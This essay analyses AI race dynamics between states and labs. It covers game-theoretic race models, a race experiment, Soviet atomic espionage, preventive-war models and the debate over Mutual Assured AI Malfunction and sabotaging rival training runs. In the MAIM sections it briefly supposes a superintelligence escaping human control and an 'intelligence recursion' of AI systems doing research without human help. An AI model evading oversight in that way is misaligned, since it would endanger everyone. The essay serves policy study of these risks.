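Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the team behind can expect s × (1 − enmity). To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − lead, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to get. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s being greater than lead / enmity. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the other team a reason to overtake, so it chooses

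$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{lead}}{\text{enmity}}\right)$$

In the paper's formula, when enmity is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.9, the chance is 10%. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to 60% and zero respectively, because a team that minds its rival's success less will take less risk to prevent it.

The formula also implies that a state can make itself worse off by investing more. At enmity 0.5, a state that is 0.9 behind can expect 0.5, because the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety. If the state spends heavily and narrows the gap to 0.2, it still loses the race, but the leader now cuts its safety to 0.4 and the state can expect only 0.2. A state that learns it can't overtake a lab before the lab's run ends might therefore do better to save its money, at least if this is the last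 race that matters.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and an upper limit. The higher the limit, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.

| Upper limit of capability | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows |
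|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is always safest when nobody knows anything. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description is less convincing for labs that can predict a model's test scores before training it.

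According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more the teams know. The fourth row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little, is an exception, because teams that know everything are safer there than teams that know only their own capability. In most of the other rows, full knowledge is worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. With full knowledge, two strong teams also take big risks if they are close in capability.

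Nobody knows how to convert ten months of compute growth into a lead of 0.2 or 0.9, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, and its results depend heavily on that assumption.

### When the leader might lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let luck affect the result. Each of two states has a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety. The chance that the first state wins is

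$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_1 - k_2))}$$

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

For example, if two states know they are exactly equal and have enmity 1, each unit of safety that one gives up raises its chance of winning by m/4, at least for small cuts. Winning is worth s, so the state gains s × m/4. It also loses 1/2, because it wins half the time and then runs the extra risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/m, so both states choose complete safety if m is 2 or less, a safety level of a third at m = 6, and a tenth at m = 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equal teams would take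 no precautions.

Revealing capabilities can therefore raise or lower risk. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one in front can be careful without much risk of losing, but states that find they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which nobody knows any capability is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own. Whether it's safer for both states to know both capabilities depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, this is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

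The reason is that decisiveness affects states differently depending on whether they know their rival's capability. When two closely matched states know each other's capability, even a little luck makes cutting safety much less rewarding, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability expect a larger gap between winner and loser, so a little luck changes their calculation less.

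Public knowledge makes a perfectly decisive race more dangerous only if capability matters enough compared with cutting corners. At the settings of the main example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give such a race a 49% chance of disaster with or without public knowledge. In that example, public knowledge therefore adds danger only in races that are decisive but still leave something to luck.

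Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and the race had become much more decisive.

Frontier AI seems to have some features of both stages. Labs can forecast a good deal about a large run, but as GPT-5 showed, the larger run doesn't always produce the better model. If it did, a rival would learn a lot about its position from the size of a run. The race would also be more decisive, and that is the kind of race in which it is most dangerous for everyone to know the size of a run.

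The paper illustrates these effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

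That case can also suggest that knowing the true scale of a rival's programme does not always restrain a state's own investment. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of these missiles. The build-up may have continued because factories, budgets and military plans were by then hard to reverse. A state that has already ordered its data centres may be just as slow to cut back.

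The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 shows the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given little priority to speed in the American satellite programme, but he sped it up once everyone could see the Soviet lead, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. The paper contrasts this with South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model well, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that the model would predict other races.

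### Secret knowledge and shared knowledge

In both models, full information means that each state knows the other's capability and knows that the other knows. But after a spy's report, one state knows more and the other doesn't realise it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future research, but the formulas by Armstrong and colleagues are enough to work out a simple case.

Suppose states A and B have enmity 1 and capabilities of up to 2. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability. Now suppose A secretly learns B's capability, and B goes on as before. If A has a capability of 1, it would normally set its safety at 0.5. If it learns that B has only 0.4, it can raise its safety to almost 0.8 and still win. If it learns that B has 1.4, it has to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to win, and at enmity 1 it would rather do that than lose. If A had a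 capability of only 0.5, it couldn't beat a B with 1.4 even with no safety at all, and might as well give up.

The table gives the average over all possible capabilities. A state's result is its chance of winning without a disaster.

| What the states know | A's result | B's result | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| A also secretly knows B's | 0.50 | 0.17 | 33% |
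| Both know both, and each knows that the other knows | 0.29 | 0.29 | 42% |

Secret knowledge improves A's result by half. Because B doesn't react, A can't do worse by knowing more, by Good's theorem. All of A's gain comes at B's expense. In this example the chance of disaster doesn't change, because the cases where A can increase safety exactly offset those where it cuts safety to win.

If both states know everything, each does worse than if it knew only its own capability. Suppose A's capability is 1.8 and B's is 1.7. If they don't know how close they are, both are fairly careful, and A wins with a safety level of 0.9. If they do know, B would overtake A if A stayed careful, so A has to cut its safety level to 0.1. The information is accurate and A gave up nothing to get it, but it hurts A because B has it too and A must guard against what B will do.

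Each state would therefore like to see the other's plans in secret, but both lose if each sees the other's plans and both know it. A lab that publishes the size of its next run creates this shared knowledge, at least about its own plans. A spy who obtains the same figure puts his government in a better position, but only until the lab or its government notices.

Shared knowledge can also leave both states better off when luck plays a larger part and they discover a wide gap between them. A state far ahead might then want its rival to know about its lead, provided the rival would believe it.

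### What players do when they can see the score

These models assume that states calculate their best move perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. The researchers recruited players online, paired them and told them they represented companies competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis, published in July 2026, covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

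In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players could see each other's progress, earlier choices and accumulated risk.

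Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's choice in the previous round. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

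The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that pooled all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

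The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra payment at no risk. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster hurts everyone. Because every player could see the opponent's progress, we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have been more careful without that information.

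Players seem to have responded more to a rival's recklessness than to its lead. If governments watching a lab behave similarly, news that it had shortened its safety tests might matter more to them than the size of its next training run.

Role-playing exercises with more realistic rules give a similar picture. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and technology companies. Spying was widespread, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Players acting as companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often cheated on them. The facilitators drew these lessons from their experience of running the games and did not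 measure the effects.

### Racing or pausing

A state that learns its position could also use that knowledge to decide whether to negotiate. In the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, would be in two states' own interest. In their model, each state can pause, which makes its own work completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival.

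The paper's main finding is that a pause can serve both states if they think losing control of the AI would be bad enough. Another finding is that certainty encourages racing. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states in a race where the loser gets nothing. It shows how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with how good a safe win would be, before a state prefers to pause.

| | Low uncertainty (0.1) | Moderate uncertainty (0.2) |
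|---|---|---|
| State keeps pausing if its rival pauses | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| State pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 times | 2.2 times |

Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that states confident of its feasibility are more likely to race. Their equations support a narrower claim. In the formula, uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness, so the lower it is, the more likely a lead is to bring victory. One of the two states always wins, and no outcome represents superintelligence being impossible. Adding that outcome would reduce the gains and the dangers by the same proportion, leaving the choice of whether to race unchanged unless racing itself cost money.

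In practice, racing is expensive, so feasibility matters to a state's budget. A lab that commits a very large cluster to one run for months presumably expects the run to work. A rival state that learns of the plan gains some evidence that spending on that scale is worthwhile, though labs can be wrong and may have other reasons to build. This evidence could influence a sceptical finance ministry even if its forecast of the model's capability were too vague to use.

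Learning the size of a gap can also make a state less willing to keep an agreement. Suppose uncertainty is low and both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. If they are equal, neither wants to break a mutual pause. If one secretly learns that it is 0.2 behind, it will want to race while the other pauses. It would keep the agreement only if it thought a catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader would be willing to pause whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

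They conjecture, based on the work of Armstrong and colleagues, that a pause would be easier to sustain if states were less sure who was ahead. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this may not hold when the race is less decisive. Each side also needs some way to check that the other is keeping to the pause, which is hard when neither knows much about the other's training runs.

### What Soviet spies reported about American dates and output

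Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of a state stealing a rival's technical secrets during a race. Most accounts concentrate on the design of the atomic bomb, but the spies also reported when the work had begun, when important equipment would be ready and how much material the Americans were producing.

Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on an atomic bomb, and an informant in the British civil service reported the decision to the Soviet Union within days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. But Cook's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, doubted the reports he received that year and thought they were probably a trick to lure his country into expensive and useless research. Learning the correct date was therefore of little value to the Soviet government,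 because it didn't believe the information.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain sent to work on the project, later gave the Soviets a schedule for uranium separation. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium-235, which is hard to separate from other uranium. According to a Soviet report of early 1944, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, the Americans hoped to have one separation method working by early 1945 and another by July 1945. Fuchs added that the July date was optimistic.

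In September 1945, a month after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, Fuchs reported how fast it was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Soviet planners could have used that rate to estimate how many bombs the United States could build in a year. This is perhaps the closest historical parallel to learning a lab's computing capacity, because both production rates and computing capacity indicate what the other side can do next as well as what it has already done.

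Much about the project's scale was public by then. The US government had published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project, on 11 August 1945. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on several historians, reports that officials disagreed about how much harm publication did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical ones. His critics thought a rival could save a lot of time just by knowing the general outline of the American effort.

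The historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics of the Smyth Report were more right than wrong. The report showed how large the effort had been and hinted at which methods worked, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist and a textbook. Stalin had decided to copy the American route because he considered it the fastest and most reliable. Knowing the scale of a successful programme therefore helped the Soviet Union plan its own, but much of that information came from a published book.

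The design secrets had a clearer effect. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of it. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was genuine. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that the design also suited the materials they had, because the Western allies had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore and the Soviet Union would have struggled to separate enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb.

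Historians differ over how much time the spying saved. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a gain of two to three years. The Nuclear Museum cites experts who put the gain from Fuchs's information at one to two years. Gordin doubts that the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty.

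These estimates are about designs and engineering data. In none of the accounts did the reported dates or production rates change a Soviet decision. An effect may have gone unrecorded, but the Soviet leadership also had little need of this information. By the time Fuchs reported American output, the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union would probably have built one as fast as it could regardless of the American production rate.

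The case offers some evidence that greater certainty about timing can make a state bolder, although the certainty here was about the state's own weapon. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. According to the essay, without espionage the Korean War would have been substantially more likely to start later or not at all. That depends on how much of Stalin's confidence came from the stolen design and how much from the successful test, which the evidence can't separate.

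Spying also harmed diplomacy when it was discovered. In 1946 the discovery that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union may have made countries less likely to agree to international control of nuclear weapons. In the terms of the race models, his exposure probably increased enmity. Similarly, if a state stole a lab's training schedule to help it decide whether to negotiate, and the theft was discovered, the other side might no longer be willing to talk.

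## Deciding whether to disrupt a training run

A state that fears what a rival's next model could do may want to stop the lab from finishing it. Dates matter more for this decision than for theft or investment. A state that steals the weights a month after training ends still gets most of the benefit, and one that misjudges the race can change its budget the following year. But once the lab has finished the model and copied the weights, damaging the cluster no longer removes the capability. Copying is easy, since the weights of the largest K2 model would fit on an ordinary hard drive. To prevent the capability, the state has to act before then, while it is still unsure how good the model will be.

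Mistakes are also far more dangerous, because an attack on another country's data centre could lead to war even if the model would have been harmless. Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons programmes, and political scientists have studied when those governments attacked and when they waited.

### Lessons from nuclear programmes

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to become stronger. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model when a rival's decision to arm leads to such a war. They find that peace prevails if everyone can see the decision, because a state that armed openly would invite an attack and so doesn't arm. Monteiro likewise writes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that preventive war "requires uncertainty about a state's investment decision". If a state can arm in secret, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can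 react. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

Suppose a state gains 20 if it arms unnoticed and loses 50 if its rival notices and attacks. Arming is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 29%. If the gain were 200, arming would be worthwhile whenever that chance was below 80%. The more a state expects to gain from a weapon, the more reliably its rival must be able to detect the work to deter it.

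A training run fits only part of this account. A lab chooses to start one, and the data centre is usually visible. But the schedule doesn't show a rival whether the lab is building something dangerous. A lab could publish a run's start date, end date and chip count while nobody, including the lab, was sure what the model would be able to do. Labs also start large runs for ordinary commercial reasons, and few would believe a threat to attack every large run.

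*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time by modelling a state that tries to build a nuclear weapon in two stages while another state watches. Neither can predict when the programme will complete a stage, and the observer only sometimes learns which stage it has reached. If a nuclear-armed rival would be bad enough to justify a war, the observer attacks when it learns that the programme is in its last stage. It may also attack after going too long without news.

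The longer an observer goes without news, the more it should suspect that a programme is in its last stage. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance each year of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second. By Bas and Coe's formula, the observer should think it 28% likely that the programme is in its last stage after one year without news, 60% after three years and 83% after six. If the second stage were easier, with a 50% chance each year, the probability would never exceed 43%, because a programme that had got that far would probably have produced a bomb by then, and the model assumes that everyone would know.

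A rival state that hears nothing about an AI lab's success can't conclude that the lab hasn't succeeded. Finishing a model produces no explosion like a nuclear test, and the lab can use the model internally for months without announcing it.

Historical evidence on nuclear programmes supports the idea that estimated dates matter. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's analysis of 219 peacetime cases. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6% when observers thought a programme was less than four years from success, and 1.9% when they thought it was further away. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to consider an attack seriously if they believed success was near. A programme's existence alone can't explain these differences. But most governments that thought a bomb was near did not attack,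 and the comparison depends on very few events, since even 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 shows how a rival's schedule can set the deadline for an attack. The Israeli government said afterwards that it had learned of two possible dates for the reactor's start-up, in July and September, and that an attack after start-up would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. Iraq would still have been some way from a bomb once the reactor was working, but Israel was not willing to wait until then to attack.

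An estimate that little time remains can also help a government justify an attack it already wants to make. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it presented the strike as a response to a near-term nuclear danger. According to The Cipher Brief, most intelligence agencies and experts had believed until then that Iran had not started towards building a weapon.

The nuclear figures don't apply easily to training runs. A frontier run takes months, so every run would count as "near" by a four-year standard. Each model is also one in a series, and no end date clearly separates harmless models from dangerous ones. But a lab can usually predict the end of a run better than scientists could predict the success of a weapons programme, so a rival can learn more from its schedule about when the work will finish.

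In the Bas and Coe model, better monitoring can raise or lower the total chance of war. It makes mistaken wars less likely, because the observer seldom goes without news long enough to attack on suspicion alone. But it also detects more programmes in their last stage, which leads to more justified attacks. When it shows that a programme is still in its first stage, the observer is more willing to wait, which gives the programme time to succeed.

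A rival that knows a programme is close to success may also negotiate. In separate work, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when observers believe it is nearly complete. In a late deal, the rival has to offer the state running the programme more, and backs the offer with the threat of immediate conflict. If the state expects such an offer, it has a reason to reject an early deal and keep working. A lab's government might do the same if it thought a rival would offer more as the end of a run approached.

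### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe that the great powers are already close to a stand-off over AI. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that raced to build it might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, they argue, the rival would disable the project before it neared completion. A state that expected this would have less reason to start the project.

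"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an arrangement in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The resemblance is limited, since states under MAIM threaten to act first rather than to retaliate for an attack.

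To make the stand-off safer, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain in advance how they would respond to different threats, so that nobody mistakes a limited response for the start of a war. They also propose that governments put large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and give each other enough information to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. Their precedent for sharing information is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries make unarmed flights over each other's territory to check for military preparations. AI systems might eventually inspect data centres and report only whether the centres comply with an agreement, without revealing the lab's secrets.

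Schedules could be part of this exchange, but Hendrycks's example of a red line, an activity that would trigger a response, is an "intelligence recursion" rather than a training run. In a recursion, thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A lab would do this with a model it had already trained. A rival that knows when training ends can therefore estimate when a recursion could begin, but cannot tell from that date whether the lab plans one.

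### Whether a rival could recognise the danger

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends too heavily on what a rival can observe about computing, chips and data centres. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data could matter just as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed when it surprised senior American officials.

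Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Attacking because of this mistake could start a war. Or American spies might miss a new model design, and China could become dominant before the United States responded.

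If dangerous projects are rare, even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 in every 100 large runs are dangerous, and a rival's analysts recognise 90% of these but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. They will raise about 14 alarms, of which only four or five will be correct. A stricter standard of evidence would reduce the false alarms but would miss more of the dangerous runs. Knowing exactly when each run ends wouldn't help the analysts tell which runs are dangerous.

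AI Frontiers also doubts that observers could keep up with rapid progress. A lab might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone outside understood it. A government that feared this would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking while it still could. Its rival, expecting an attack, might then attack first. Spying could make matters worse, because the target can't easily tell whether a spy wants to check on its progress or steal its work.

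The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of the most advanced AI, makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that deterrence needs a red line that others can monitor, and that an intelligence recursion isn't one. Each new model gives researchers more help, so a lab could approach full automation through many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Even developers find it hard to predict a new model's skills, which post-training can add to, and a foreign government has to judge a lab's progress from a distance.

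MIRI also considers the plan to obtain inspections through threats circular. A government needs a credible threat to get inspections, but the threat isn't credible unless inspections let the government detect violations. Threatening unrelated targets could avoid this problem, but at a much greater risk of war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. Without agreed procedures, a frightened state would be more likely to attack early or by mistake. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the exact limit.

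The first part of this reply is persuasive but incomplete. States would spy on each other and worry about each other's projects even without MAIM, and inspections would probably help. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks and publicize their willingness to use them, so it is fair to judge the proposal by how often they would act on a false alarm.

The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker because a rival may not know when a lab crosses a red line inside a data centre. When a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, everyone knows that something serious has happened, and only the response is uncertain. Ambiguity about the response can deter a state, but it doesn't help its rival detect a violation.

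The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would be. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic who thinks it could take only days or weeks, and answer that most projections put it at months to years. The speed largely determines how useful a training schedule is to a fearful state. If a recursion would take a year, the state could wait until training had ended, watch what the lab did with the model and still have time to respond. The end of training might be its last useful warning if the recursion would take only a week.

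Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, because a lab can resume training from an earlier checkpoint. In the role-playing exercises it describes, the American and Chinese sides often interfered with each other's projects, but this only slowed their progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still valuable, since it gives governments more time to negotiate and can push a rival towards less risky methods. A state that can gain only a short delay has less reason to treat the end of training as a deadline, unless it has a plan for the extra time.

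MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Governments could monitor these activities more easily, though society would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. The important date would then be the opening of a data centre, which outsiders can often estimate already, so a lab's secret training schedule would lose most of its value to a rival deciding whether to disrupt a run.

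### A run due to end in six weeks

Suppose a foreign government learns that a lab's largest run will end in six weeks. If it thinks the model is 10% likely to be intolerably dangerous, it may use the time to strengthen its own defences and ask for talks. If it puts the chance at 50% or 75%, it may instead see the six weeks as an opportunity to attack.

A simple example shows when knowing the run's end date changes the decision. A dangerous model would do the government 100 units of harm, and an attack that stopped it would do 30, whether or not the model was really dangerous. The government expects evidence, perhaps from an inspection, that will settle whether it is. If the government doesn't know the end date, it thinks the run is equally likely to finish at any time in the next 24 weeks.

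| Chance that the model is dangerous | Evidence arrives in | If the government doesn't know the date | If it knows the run ends in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 or 8 weeks | Holds back | Holds back |
| 50% | 4 weeks | Waits for evidence | Waits for evidence |
| 50% | 8 weeks | Waits for evidence | Attacks |
| 75% | 4 weeks | Attacks | Waits for evidence |
| 75% | 8 weeks | Attacks | Attacks |

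If the government sees a 50% chance that the model will be dangerous and expects evidence in eight weeks, learning the run's end date leads it to attack. Without the date, it sees a one-in-three chance that the run will end before the evidence arrives. The expected loss from waiting is 27, slightly less than from attacking, so it waits. Once it learns that the run ends in six weeks, it knows the evidence will come too late. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 50, so it attacks, though half the time the model would have been harmless.

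If the government sees a 75% chance that an attack is needed and expects evidence in four weeks, learning when the run will end prevents an immediate attack. Without that date, waiting would lead to an average loss of 31 because the run might end first. Knowing the date lets the government wait safely for the evidence, which has a one in four chance of showing that no attack is needed.

In both cases the government expects to do better if it knows the date. The lab's country benefits only when knowing the date leads the government to wait. The result also depends on how well the attack works. If an attack only halved the harm from a dangerous model, a government that put the chance of a dangerous model at 50% would let the run finish, because its expected loss would be 55 if it attacked and 50 if it did nothing.

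The size of the run affects the decision by changing the government's estimate of the danger. As in the earlier crash programme example, news of a very large run could make an undecided government ready to act. If the government had overestimated the run's compute from the site's power use, it could attack because of that error.

The six-week deadline may be wrong too, because runs can slip. A government that attacked in the fifth week might later learn that the run would have lasted another two months, long enough for the evidence to arrive. But if the lab announced the delay beforehand, a fearful government might suspect a trick. A lab that knew a hostile state was watching might also wrongly blame sabotage for ordinary training faults, like those that made the K2 team rewind its run.

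In the table, a known date is least dangerous when good evidence arrives before it. A government that shares the end date of a run could therefore arrange for inspectors its rival trusts to visit several weeks before that date. The inspection would need to cover the lab's plans for the model as well as the run itself, because a lab can start an intelligence recursion after training has ended.
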